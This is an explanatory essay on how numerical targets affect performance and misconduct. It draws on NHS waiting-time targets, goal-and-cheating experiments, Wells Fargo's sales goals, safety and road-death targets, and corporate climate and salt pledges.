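English hospitals are an unusually well-documented example. The National Health Service (NHS), the UK's tax-funded health system, had had long waits for decades. From 2001 to 2005, the government rated each NHS trust (an organization running hospitals, ambulances or other services) from zero to three stars every year, in a system critics called "targets and terror". The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets, mostly about waiting. Trusts with three stars got more freedom to run themselves. Chief executives of trusts with none could lose their jobs, and six of the 12 trusts that got no stars in 2001 lost theirs.

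The reported gains were large. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the number of people waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005.

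Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In the year to March 2000, only one of the 17 services with comparable data exceeded 75%, and two were below 40%. Five years later, 14 of them exceeded the target and the lowest result was 71%.

That target dated from 1996, and many services missed it by a wide margin until it counted towards their star ratings. Wales set its ambulance service the same target for the end of 2001, without star ratings, and its result stayed at about 50% until 2004. A specific, difficult target seems to have done little by itself. A plausible reason, from goal-setting research, is that a goal needs commitment to work, and the English ratings gave managers a strong reason to commit.

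Economists have used these differences between the UK's countries to check whether the gains were just part of a general improvement. Propper, Sutton and colleagues compared the change in England with the change in Scotland, which had similar hospitals but did not adopt the system (*Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, 2007). They estimated that the system reduced the number of people waiting over six months by around 20%, and those waiting 12 months or more by close to 60%. Scotland also had an official maximum waiting time, so the study compares targets backed by publicity and sanctions with targets that had little such backing.

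Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming and shaming*, found a similar result using Wales as a comparison, since funding there had grown at much the same rate. For a typical English trust, they estimated that the 18-, 15- and 12-month targets cut the number of people waiting too long to zero. The 9-month target cut the number waiting between 9 and 12 months by 67%.

### How some trusts met the numbers

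The government didn't systematically check the data, much of which came from the trusts it was rating. So the evidence of misconduct is patchy and comes from scattered inspections and inquiries.

The clearest evidence of false reporting is in the ambulance times. When times are recorded accurately, the number of calls falls fairly smoothly as response times get longer. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and unusually few calls just after it, which strongly implies that staff had changed some times of between eight and nine minutes to bring them under the limit. Inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" at a third of ambulance trusts.

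Waiting lists had similar problems. In 2001 the government's auditors reported that nine trusts had adjusted their lists inappropriately, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the adjustments were made by junior staff following incorrect procedures, and others appeared deliberate. Three of the trusts had been making them for at least three years, so they must have started before the star ratings. In 2002 another official body spot-checked 41 trusts and found evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

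Patient surveys give some idea of how much the official figures for emergency departments exaggerated. Officially, 96% of patients spent less than four hours there in 2004/05, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported this, up from 69% two years earlier. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but that should affect both surveys about equally, so the rise suggests a real improvement that was smaller than the official one.

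Other trusts reported accurate numbers but made them misleading. In surveys, doctors described hospitals bringing in extra staff and canceling operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. Some hospitals delayed the start of the four-hour clock by leaving patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Those ambulances couldn't answer other calls. There were also strong allegations that ambulance services moved depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes, which would have made rural patients wait longer.

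The target that patients should be able to get an appointment with a family doctor within two working days was especially easy to game. Many practices met it by refusing to book appointments any further ahead, and in one survey 30% of patients said they couldn't book three or more working days in advance. Performance on the target improved, but patients who wanted to book for the following week were worse off.

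The worst documented harm came from neglecting unmeasured work. A hospital eye service in Bristol had a waiting-time target for new patients but none for follow-up appointments. It met the target by canceling and delaying follow-ups, and at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. New patients were seen sooner, so auditors checking the waiting-time data would have found nothing wrong.

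### Whether patients lost out overall

These cases show that a target can do serious harm, but not how common the harm was. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) looked for harm across the whole system, using the comparison with Scotland and data on individual English hospitals.

Average waits fell by 13 days, and hospitals treated more patients with planned admissions. Propper and colleagues found no sign that hospitals neglected other work by treating fewer emergencies or sending patients home sooner. They also found no evidence that the quality of care fell, and on some measures it rose.

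They did find some gaming. Hospitals kept a "deferred" list for people who weren't ready for treatment, and only the "active" waiting list counted towards the targets. English hospitals suspended some patients from the active list and removed others. Propper and colleagues concluded from their quality measures that this had not harmed patients' health, though people taken off a list may have suffered in ways that hospital records don't capture.

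Critics also feared that hospitals would treat people who were close to the time limit before sicker people who had joined the list more recently. Propper and colleagues found no evidence of this, but Besley and colleagues found some evidence that hospitals reshuffled patients in the early years to meet particular targets, which raised the average wait. The studies used different comparison countries and data, and the practice may have faded as the targets tightened.

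A later study by Elkomy and Cookson, published in 2018, is less reassuring about neglect. It covered 161 English trusts and is summarized in *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, published by OHE, a British health economics institute that Cookson was about to lead. According to the summary, trusts with shorter average waits had more patients readmitted within 28 days, which might mean they discharged some people too early to free up beds. But patients at those trusts also reported larger health gains. These are correlations between trusts, so they don't show that the targets caused either result.

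On this evidence, the waiting-time targets probably did more good than harm. That fits the worked example, because the NHS also received large increases in funding at the time, so hospitals could use the extra money and staff to shorten the queue without taking as much from other patients. The same targets with a fixed budget might well have had a worse result.

Waiting time was also an unusually good measure, because patients care about the wait itself and hospitals can time it. Much of the quality of medical care is harder to measure, and the star ratings reflected little of it. A 2004 study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

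### Stopping at the target

A target can also hold back people who could easily beat it, because once they have met it they have no reason to improve and some reason to relax. Bevan and Hood call this a threshold effect. The worker in the earlier example stopped at exactly 15 units, and ambulance services that reached 75% in the first year of star ratings tended not to go far beyond it.

Setting each year's target from the previous year's result keeps the target difficult for everyone, but it punishes success, because a manager who does very well this year will face a harder target next year. Soviet factory managers understood this, and the economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958 that a wise director would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%. Researchers found the same behavior in response to the NHS's cost targets in the 1990s.

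Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets, since hardly anyone wanted the old waiting times back, but they recommended independent audits of the data and less predictable checks. Drivers, for example, may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is on or exactly what speed will trigger it. The speed limit is still a precise number, but this uncertainty gives drivers more reason to keep to it everywhere.

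## Cheating and risk-taking when a goal is about to be missed

The spike in ambulance times at eight minutes strongly implies that staff altered records, but it can't show whether the same people would have been honest without a target. An experiment can test this. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates seven rounds of a word puzzle and let them mark their own work. In each round, students had one minute to make English words from seven letters.

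The researchers set the goal at nine words a round, which only about one person in ten had managed in a pilot study. They told 57 students to do their best and gave them $10 each. Another 44 got the nine-word goal and the same $10. The other 53 got the goal and an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills, from which they could keep $2 for each round in which they met the goal.

After the last round, the experimenters left the room. The students checked their words against Scrabble dictionaries and ticked a box for each round to report whether they had made nine or more words. They then put their unsigned workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes. The last puzzle in each student's workbook used a unique set of letters that also appeared on that student's answer sheet, so the researchers could match each student's claims to the words they had written without knowing who the student was.

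| Group | Students who overstated at least once | Overstated when exactly one word short | Rounds that reached nine words | Rounds reported as reaching nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Goal | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds | 13.0% | 17.7% |
| Goal with reward | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds | 24.3% | 33.3% |

Most students were honest, even with cash in an envelope and nobody watching. Those who lied tended to do so when they were close to the goal. Students with goals who overstated some rounds and admitted missing others averaged 7.5 valid words in the rounds they overstated and 5.0 in the rounds they admitted missing. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and that missing a goal narrowly is more painful than missing it by a lot.

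Students with goals overstated their results significantly more often than they understated them, while the do-your-best group did both at about the same rate. Careless counting can't explain this pattern, because careless students would have understated their results about as often as they overstated them.

The evidence that an unpaid goal causes lying is fairly weak. Ten of the 44 students with an unpaid goal overstated their performance, compared with 6 of the 57 told to do their best. That is about five more liars than the do-your-best rate would have produced. The researchers got p = 0.048 using a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, but an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.10. Combining both goal groups (26 of 97) strengthens the result, with a two-sided p of about 0.02. The reward group did not lie significantly more than the group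 with only a goal.

The lies also made the goal look more effective than it was. Students with an unpaid goal reached nine words about 31% more often than the do-your-best group according to the answer sheets, but 8% more often according to the workbooks. Anyone who evaluates a target by asking people whether they met it risks overestimating its effect in the same way.

The students told to do their best had no nine-word target, so they lost nothing by admitting that they had made fewer. A vague instruction leaves little to lie about, since someone who has made five words can still say they did their best, and nobody can check that claim with a dictionary.

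### Hard goals, one after another

Because people at work rarely have just one target, Welsh and Ordóñez (2014), in *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, gave students five rounds of problems under one of five patterns of goals: high throughout, low throughout, rising, falling, or "do your best". The study had 159 undergraduates, according to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*, or about 32 per pattern.

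In an experiment described in the University of Notre Dame's *The Potential Danger of Lofty Goals*, students earned $1 for each goal they met and reported their own scores. They threw away their worksheets, which carried hidden codes so that the researchers could check the scores. Before each round, they filled in a survey about how depleted they felt. Students whose goals were high throughout, or started high and fell, felt more depleted and falsified their scores significantly more than the others.

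The groups with rising and falling goals behaved differently even though both faced high goals at some point. People miss harder goals more often and so have more occasions to lie, but that alone doesn't explain why the timing of the high goals mattered.

Welsh and Ordóñez explain the cheating through the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited resource. Pursuing a hard goal uses up some of that resource, leaving less for resisting the temptation to cheat. On this theory, students who began with high goals would have run low on self-control early.

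That theory has done badly in large tests. *Development of a within subject repeated measures ego depletion paradigm* (2018) reports that in 2016 Hagger and colleagues found no evidence of depletion among 2,141 participants in 23 laboratories. Critics objected that the tasks were not typical of depletion research, so for *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues asked experts on depletion to propose the tasks. At some laboratories, participants crossed out every letter "e" in a text, under instructions that demanded more or less self-control, and then worked on unsolvable geometric puzzles until they gave up.

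Across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, the effect was 0.06 and not statistically significant. Vohs had defended the theory in print, so the test was unlikely to be biased against it. The planned analysis excluded 30% of participants for reasons such as making too many errors or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was statistically significant but still tiny, at 0.08. The effect was larger among people who reported more fatigue.

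*The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, a defense of the theory, describes depleted people as saving their remaining energy rather than having run out, so they can still perform well if they are paid enough.

None of those laboratories measured lying, so their results don't contradict what Welsh and Ordóñez observed, but they do make depletion a doubtful explanation for it. Students may have felt depleted because they kept missing their goals, and missing a goal also gives people a reason to lie.

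Habit is another possible explanation. *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?*, from the W. P. Carey School of Business, describes other research by Welsh in which small transgressions led to larger ones over time. A student with a high goal in the first round may lie at once and then find it easier to keep lying, while a student who starts with easy goals may have no reason to lie for several rounds. The students with rising goals had also practiced by the time their goals became hard.

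Welsh's doctoral dissertation, *Extending the Self-Regulatory Model Linking High Goals and Unethical Behavior* (2014), supervised by Ordóñez, tested the depletion model in a further experiment. Welsh predicted that stronger commitment would make high goals more depleting and that a subtle ethical cue would make depleted people cheat less. The results generally did not support the model.

A later paper, *Motivated to disengage*, proposes instead that people with high goals find ways to excuse misconduct that helps them reach the goal, and that this depends on how committed they are. If so, the commitment that makes hard goals work could also lead to misconduct. But in the word-puzzle experiment, students who lied were no more committed to the goal than those who didn't.

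### Goals to learn

If people lie to avoid admitting that they missed a score, a goal without a score should tempt them less. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, compared outcome goals (much the same as performance goals) with learning goals in laboratory and field studies. Outcome goals increased unethical behavior by putting people in a "prevention focus", in which they mainly want to avoid failing. The effect was stronger when the goal was harder. Learning goals reduced unethical behavior without reducing performance, even when they were difficult.

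*How to Set Goals That Lessen the Temptation to Cheat* (2020) seems to describe one of the experiments. In it, 231 university students solved three rounds of anagrams. In the last round, they only had to tick a box next to each anagram they had solved, without showing their solutions.

Welsh's advice on prevention focus has varied. In 2016, Welsh recommended it as a protection against sliding into misconduct, because people who are on guard against ethical lapses avoid them. The differing advice is consistent if the effect of prevention focus depends on what people are trying to prevent. An accountant who fears making a false entry will behave differently from one who fears missing the quarterly figure.

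These results give a second reason to use learning goals, which already had an advantage for people who don't know how to do a task. However, finding no drop in performance doesn't prove that there wasn't one. An employer who needs a certain number of loans processed by Friday also can't easily replace that number with a goal to learn about loans.

### Who has repeated the finding

There seems to be no direct replication of the 2004 experiment and no meta-analysis of goals and cheating. Ordóñez and Welsh (2015), in *Immoral goals*, reviewed the studies without pooling them, and *Motivated to disengage* still described the literature as "nascent". A few people also ran much of the research. Ordóñez worked on both the 2004 and 2014 experiments, and Welsh worked on most of the later ones.

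In a more independent test in 2010, Cadsby, Song and Tapon paid people for solving anagrams in one of three ways: a bonus for reaching a target, a fixed rate per word, or prizes for the best performers. People solved about as many under each scheme, but they made significantly more false claims about the words they had found when their pay depended on a target. This is good evidence that paying a lump sum at a threshold encourages lying. The study didn't test goals without money, where the evidence is weakest.

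### Gambling to reach the number

Someone about to miss a goal can also take a risk to reach it without cheating. Larrick, Heath and Wu, who had proposed that goals act as reference points, tested this in 2009. Ordóñez and colleagues report that people with specific, challenging goals chose riskier strategies and gambles than people with easier or vaguer goals.

Diminishing sensitivity can explain why people take risks when they are about to miss a goal. Suppose the goal is 30 units and the penalty for falling d units short is 4√d, as before. A safe method will produce 21 units, which is 9 short, for a penalty of 12. A risky method has an even chance of producing 30 units or only 5. Its penalty is zero if it works and 20 if it fails, so its average penalty is 10, lower than the safe method's.

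The person therefore chooses the risky method, although it produces 17.5 units on average and the safe one produces 21. With a goal of 20, the safe method would be enough, and the person would have no reason to gamble. This preference depends on the penalty growing more slowly far from the goal. If each missing unit added the same penalty of 2, the total would be 18 for the safe method and 25 on average for the gamble. An all-or-nothing bonus would also favor the gamble, because the safe method has no chance of earning it.

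Knight, Durham and Locke found in 2001 that teams with harder goals used riskier strategies in a computer game. A company may want its staff to try methods that could fail, but risk-taking is more worrying when someone else bears the losses, as when a bank makes doubtful loans to meet a lending target.

Goals have a similar effect on negotiators, who demand more and reach fewer deals. A seller who would be satisfied with $270,000 for a house might set a goal of $300,000 and then turn down the only buyer's offer of $290,000. Ordóñez and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators with goals failed to reach a deal more often than those without, and in which their larger demands left less for both sides to share. They can also easily imagine a negotiator making the opposite mistake, reaching the goal and accepting a deal that more bargaining would have improved.

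### The 2009 dispute

*Goals Gone Wild*, by Ordóñez and colleagues, combined these findings with the work on neglect and argued that managers should treat goals like a prescription drug, with a warning label and close supervision. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham replied in the same issue of the journal with *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009). In August, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues published a rejoinder, *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), which quotes the main charges and answers them one by one.

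Locke and Latham's main complaint was that the case rested on "largely anecdotes", such as the stories of Sears, Enron and the Ford Pinto. They were right that such stories can't show that goals caused the harm, because each company also had its own managers, pay schemes and competitors, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the goal. The rejoinder argues that anecdotes are a good reason to investigate, and compares them to early reports of heart attacks among people taking the painkiller Vioxx. That is reasonable, but the rejoinder then adds two more anecdotes with the same weakness, about General Motors and the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

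The rejoinder is stronger when it points to controlled experiments on cheating, risk and neglect. Locke and Latham accepted the word-puzzle result with "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" Ordóñez and colleagues agreed that it wasn't, because, they said, most goal-setting experiments give people no opportunity to cheat. If an experimenter counts the finished problems, participants can't misreport them. Hundreds of such experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about how often goals lead to lying.

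Locke and Latham also regarded the harms as known pitfalls of goals that managers set or supervise badly. They had some grounds for calling them known, since Seijts and Latham had warned in 2005 that ambitious goals without guidance on how to reach them sometimes lead to unethical behavior. In 2006, Latham and Locke recommended control systems, ethical leadership and firing offenders, however much money they brought in. The critics replied that most of these remedies were untested.

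The word-puzzle experiment is some evidence against the idea that only badly set goals cause cheating. Its goal was specific and at the 90th percentile, as Locke advises, and the researchers told students that it was difficult but realistic and that many others had reached it. Nobody supervised the students, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether good controls would have prevented the lying. If every goal that leads to cheating counts as badly set, no evidence could disprove the idea, but it also can't help a manager choose a goal.

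The two sides also disagreed about how to weigh the evidence. According to the critics, Locke and Latham thought a large body of causal research on benefits should outweigh a few causal studies of harm. Ordóñez and colleagues said one large harm can cancel many small gains. Both positions depend on how often serious harm occurs and how bad it is, and neither side had figures for that.

Locke and Latham also accused their critics of believing that goals belong "only in the narrowest of circumstances". The critics replied that the quotation was taken out of context, because they had been describing a claim by two other researchers, King and Burton. But the critics had described their own cautious approach as consistent with that claim, so Locke and Latham's reading was only a little unfair.

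The tone was poor on both sides. Locke and Latham called their opponents "reporters with an axe to grind", which led CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* to cover the exchange as a scuffle. The critics objected to personal attacks, although *Goals Gone Wild* had called advocates of goal setting "publishing juggernauts" who had neglected scientific rigor. The last reply was Latham and Locke's *Science and Ethics*, in the August 2009 issue.

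The critics showed that the kind of goal Locke and Latham recommend can make some people lie or gamble when circumstances allow it. They did not establish their stronger claim that the damage outweighs the benefits in many situations. Locke and Latham successfully defended the finding that goals raise performance, which their critics had not denied, but had little evidence that the side effects are rare or easy to prevent.

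### Wells Fargo

The most thoroughly investigated example since then is Wells Fargo, a large American bank that pushed its branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible. In September 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, found that employees had opened accounts without customers' knowledge or consent to meet sales goals and earn bonuses. The bank's own analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers might not have authorized. In some cases, employees briefly moved a customer's money into a new account to make the account look genuine. Mooncamp, which sells goal-management software, puts the total at roughly 3.5 million potentially unauthorized accounts.

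In 2020 Wells Fargo paid $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. It admitted that between 2002 and 2016 it had pressured employees to meet unrealistic sales goals, which led thousands of them to give customers millions of accounts or products under false pretenses or without consent. Some senior managers knew about the misconduct as early as 2002.

Locke and Latham could fairly call these badly set goals, since the bank admitted they were unrealistic. The case is harder to reconcile with the remedies, because Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over sales misconduct in the five years before the 2016 settlement and the misconduct continued. Firing offenders evidently wasn't enough while the goals and the pressure stayed the same.

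No one can say how much of the blame belongs to the goals, because employees also had bonuses to earn and jobs to keep. They were more like the students with envelopes of cash than those who only had a number to reach, but they had far more at stake than $2 a round. Days after the settlement, Wells Fargo announced that it would end product sales goals in its retail bank.

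## Targets set by firms and governments, including safety targets

Wells Fargo is one bank, so its case can't show what targets usually do to whole organizations. Experimenters assign goals at random, but nobody can randomly give a country a target for road deaths, and companies rarely let researchers choose their targets. Most of the evidence therefore compares organizations that chose a target with organizations that didn't. A government that announces a target may already have a plan and the money for it, so deaths might have fallen without the target.

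Organizations don't choose the difficulty of their targets at random either. In *Economic Determinants and Consequences of Performance Target Difficulty*, Kim, Matějka and Park (2023) found that companies set easier earnings targets in annual bonus plans when markets were uncertain, when they were worried about keeping their executives, and when the chief executive was hard to remove. If a company with an easy target then does badly, the cause could be the target, the market or the chief executive.

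### Safe behavior on the factory floor

Studies of workplace safety most resemble laboratory experiments, because the researchers themselves introduced the goals. In 1984 Reber and Wallin introduced safety training at a farm machinery factory, then specific goals for safe behavior, then feedback. Safe behavior improved at each step.

Cooper and colleagues (1994) tried a similar approach in a British factory with about 540 employees on three shifts. They used accident records and interviews to work out which behaviors mattered most, and wrote a checklist for each of the 14 departments. They trained 48 employees to observe their colleagues and fill in the checklists. After four to six weeks of observation, each department helped set its own improvement goals and saw its results on a graph every week. Safety scores rose significantly and the factory's accident rate fell.

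But Cooper and colleagues did not find a statistical relationship between higher scores and fewer accidents, which should have appeared if safer behavior was preventing accidents. The factory may have had too few accidents to show it. Departments averaged about 39 people, and most weeks probably passed without an accident whether or not people were behaving safely. Some observers may also have become more generous scorers, since they knew the goals and were scoring their own colleagues.

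A separate article by Cooper, *Goal setting for safety*, reports that accidents connected with the behaviors that had goals did fall. This is more convincing than the overall accident rate, because a general improvement in the factory would have reduced other accidents too.

A larger study, *Managerial support and feedback consequences on behavioral safety maintenance* (2006), followed 55 work groups at a paper mill for 70 weeks and reported a 45% drop in injuries. Support from managers mattered, but how often observers did their rounds appeared unrelated to the safety scores. Researchers in both studies introduced goals along with observers, feedback and attention from management, so they are good evidence for the whole package but much weaker evidence for the goals alone.

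### Targets for reported injuries

Many employers instead set a target for the number of injuries, since injuries are what they want to prevent. But the count usually depends on workers reporting their own injuries. A worker with a sprained wrist may keep quiet if a report would end the team's injury-free record or cost everyone a bonus.

In 1999, Pransky and colleagues published a case study of industrial sites where fewer than 5% of workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year. When the researchers asked the workers directly, half had persistent work-related problems, and about 30% had lost time or had their duties restricted. Workers' reasons for not reporting included fear of reprisal and a belief that pain was a normal part of the job. Interviews with managers suggested that their wish to reach a goal of no reported injuries had created further barriers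 to reporting.

The study had no comparable sites without such a goal, so it can't show how much of the underreporting the goal caused. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, found little research on whether safety incentives affect reporting, although several experts thought that rewarding low injury rates discouraged it. This gap matters because an employer would see the reported injury rate fall whether the target prevented injuries or discouraged workers from reporting them.

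Companies can also appear successful by meeting targets that are too easy. *Determinants and Consequences of ESG Target Difficulty in CEO Compensation Contracts* examined environmental and social targets in the pay of US chief executives between 2006 and 2020. Companies with easier targets had more workplace safety incidents and worse air emissions, but socially responsible investors were more likely to invest in companies that met or beat their targets. The easy targets may not have caused the incidents, since a board that sets easy targets for its chief executive may also be lax about safety. But investors who judge companies by whether they met their targets will tend to favor those that set easy ones.

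### Countries with road death targets

Deaths are harder to hide than minor injuries, and many governments have set numerical targets for reducing road deaths. In *Association between setting quantified road safety targets and road fatality reduction*, Wong, Sze and colleagues (2006) studied 14 countries that set such targets between 1981 and 1999. They compared deaths before and after each target with the trend in a group of countries that had no target at the time. Most of the countries with targets had fewer deaths afterwards.

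A later review, *Effectiveness of Targets for Road Safety* (2020), gives estimates of the difference. The engineering consultancy WSP wrote it with Loughborough University for the UK's Department for Transport. Wong and colleagues had estimated that targets were associated with 17.4% fewer deaths. Allsop and colleagues then found a mistake in the test for deciding which countries belonged in each comparison group, and correcting it reduced the estimate to 10.4%. Their note, *An update on the association between setting quantified road safety targets* (2011), concluded that the main message still held. An earlier study by Elvik (2001) found a smaller advantage of 5.6% over about seven and a half years.

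WSP then looked at the period after 2010, when most countries with good data had adopted a new target. By 2019, deaths had fallen 23% in countries with a target and 12% in countries without one. The two groups had improved at similar rates from 2005 to 2010, which makes the comparison fairer.

However, the group without targets had only four countries: Canada, Israel, Switzerland and the UK. (WSP lists New Zealand in place of the UK at one point.) The UK was only partly without targets, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had their own. Deaths fell 43% in Switzerland, one of the best results anywhere. It had banned new and professional drivers from drinking at all before driving, increased the penalties for serious speeding and improved dangerous stretches of road.

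WSP concludes that nobody can separate the effect of a target from the effect of the strategy around it. Wong and Sze, who both worked on the 2006 study, similarly accept in *Is the effect of quantified road safety targets sustainable* that targets may not themselves cause the fall in deaths, but they regard them as a useful sign of how committed the authorities are. On that view, a target is informative even if it has no effect, because governments that intend to act are more likely to set one.

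### Britain with and without a target

Britain adopted national targets in 1987, renewed them in 2000 and dropped them in 2011. WSP calculated how fast deaths fell in each period.

| Period | National target | Average yearly fall in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1986 | None | 122 |
| 1987–2000 | A third fewer casualties | 180 |
| 2001–2010 | 40% fewer people killed or seriously injured | 178 |
| From 2011 | None | 5 |

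Other changes may help explain why progress stopped after Britain dropped the target. The years just before 2011 included a deep recession, which changed how much people traveled, so deaths were unusually low when the period without a target began. Britain also seems to have done less to catch dangerous drivers. Police breath tests after collisions fell from 192,826 in 2010 to 44,337 in 2019. Dropping the target may have made ministers and police less interested in road safety, or an earlier loss of interest may have led to both the dropped target and the weaker enforcement.

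WSP used a statistical model to try to allow for the economy, police numbers, newer cars and other influences. Neither of the strategies with targets had a significant effect on the death rate, while the strategy without a target was associated with a significantly higher rate. The model doesn't deserve much weight, though, because its results have more new cars on the road reducing deaths in the 1990s and increasing them in the following decade, which is hard to explain.

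The Department for Transport's *Road Safety Strategy* (2026), published in January, gave Britain a road safety target again, a 65% cut in the number of people killed or seriously injured by 2035. Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* describes the 2025 casualty figures as the first benchmark against the new strategy, but they can't show whether the target works because they cover the year before the strategy came out. Deaths fell 4% from 2024, to 1,538, but the number of people killed or seriously injured rose 1.5%. Highways Magazine's *Official figures show patchy progress road safety* reports that National Highways, the company that runs England's main roads, missed its own safety target.

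### Missing a hard target and still improving

Countries often miss their targets for reducing road deaths. In 2010 European Union members agreed to halve road deaths by 2020. By 2019 deaths had fallen by an average of 23.7%, and WSP expected no member to reach the target, although Greece was close. The United Nations also wanted to halve road deaths worldwide by 2020, but TRL's *How many road deaths is too many* reports little progress in most regions between 2010 and 2016.

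Countries are more likely to miss harder targets. Sze, Wong and Lee, in *The Likelihood of Achieving Quantified Road Safety Targets*, examined 55 targets from 29 countries. For targets that required deaths to fall by at least 4.5% a year, or about 37% over ten years, the odds of success were about a ninth as high as for easier ones. If an easier target had a 75% chance of success, a comparable hard one would have a chance of about 25%.

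Cui, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of quantitative safety targets on road fatality reduction*, found the same pattern in about 20 years of data from 34 mostly wealthy countries. They conclude that an excessively ambitious target doesn't necessarily improve road safety and gets in the way of the expected reductions. Their measure doesn't support the second claim, because it divides the deaths the target allowed by the deaths that occurred, so a score above 1 means a country beat its target.

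Suppose two countries each have 1,000 road deaths a year, and each is scored by dividing its target number of deaths by the actual number. One aims for a 10% cut and achieves 12%, which leaves 880 deaths and a score of 1.02. The other aims for a 50% cut and achieves 35%, which leaves 650 deaths and a score of 0.77. The more ambitious country has failed by this measure, yet it has 230 fewer deaths. In laboratory experiments, too, hard goals produce better results on average, although most people miss them. To find out whether ambitious targets help, researchers would need to compare deaths rather than scores.

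Companies seem to show the opposite pattern. Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016) studied carbon targets that companies had reported to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a nonprofit that collects environmental data. Companies with more difficult targets completed a higher percentage of them. Part of the reason may be that harder targets led companies to make more effort, as goal-setting theory would suggest. But the companies set their own targets and reported their own progress, and a company that has already found cheap ways to cut emissions can safely choose a hard target.

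In that study, the advantage of hard targets was smaller when companies offered money for meeting them, which fits Locke and Latham's warning about bonuses for very difficult goals. The advantage was larger for projects that needed more novel knowledge, whereas hard performance goals tend to hurt beginners in experiments. This difference may arise because a company has years to reach a carbon target and can hire people who already know how to do the work, while an air traffic trainee in an experiment has ten minutes to land planes.

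In 2017 Gary and colleagues tested extremely hard targets in an experiment, though with people running simulated companies. They gave some participants moderate goals and others "stretch" goals, which looked almost out of reach. A few people with stretch goals did very well, but many others abandoned the goal for a lower one or concentrated on avoiding bankruptcy. Stretch goals did not raise average performance, but they made results vary much more and made people more willing to take risks.

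Stretch goals may owe some of their reputation in business to selective reporting. Companies that set an extreme target and reach it make good stories, while those that quietly abandon one are unlikely to appear in management books. Someone who studied only the successes would conclude that stretch goals work, even if the average company gained nothing.

### Climate targets that fell due in 2020

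When many companies choose the same deadline, researchers can check for quietly abandoned targets. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang looked for the outcomes of emissions targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020. They later published the research in *Nature Climate Change*.

They found that 633 companies had met their targets and 88 had failed. For the other 320, or 31%, they could find no information on the outcome. Finnair, Finland's national airline, was one of these. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), but included two new ones, to roughly halve emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

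The success rate depends heavily on what happened at the companies that did not report an outcome. Among those that did, 88% succeeded. If all the others failed, the overall rate would be 61%. The true rate is probably between the two, since companies have more reason to announce success than failure.

Even the companies that reported failure did so discreetly. Lu and colleagues found 2020 sustainability reports for 78 of the 88, and only 26 of these acknowledged that the target was not fully met. Just 16 said so plainly, using terms such as "missing" the target. None of the 88 issued a press release about the failure, and the media covered only three of them. All three had already admitted it in their own reports, so the researchers found no sign that journalists had discovered any of the failures independently.

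Lu and colleagues also found no significant penalty for companies that missed their targets, whether in share prices, trading volumes, shareholder proposals, media coverage or environmental ratings. Announcing a new target, however, attracted plenty of favorable attention. If a company is praised for setting a target and not penalized for missing it, it has a reason to set targets even when it has no plan to reach them.

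The targets still have some use. Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021), in *Firm Commitments*, found that companies that made emissions commitments went on to cut their emissions further. As with road deaths, some of them might have made the cuts anyway. Even so, an outsider could look up the 2020 targets and find that 88 companies had missed them, which would have been impossible if the companies had promised only to "work towards a greener future".

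### Salt targets and the Responsibility Deal

In 2011 the UK's Department of Health launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which food, alcohol and other companies made voluntary pledges to improve public health in England. Some pledges were specific, such as alcohol companies' promise to remove a billion units of alcohol from the market by the end of 2015. Many were vague, such as a commitment to foster a culture of responsible drinking.

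Knai and colleagues evaluated the food and alcohol pledges and judged that companies had mostly promised things they were already doing or would probably have done anyway. They also judged that the progress reports were often too poor to show what had changed. Companies had helped write the pledges and, unsurprisingly, preferred ones that required little of them.

Britain had earlier taken a more demanding, though also voluntary, approach to salt. In 2006 the Food Standards Agency, a government body, published numerical targets for the salt in dozens of kinds of food, from bread to breakfast cereals. It also monitored manufacturers and ran a public campaign about salt. Average salt intake fell by about 15%, from 9.5 grams a day in 2000–01 to 8.1 grams in 2011. Researchers measured intake from urine samples, so the figures did not depend on company reports or people's memories of what they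 ate.

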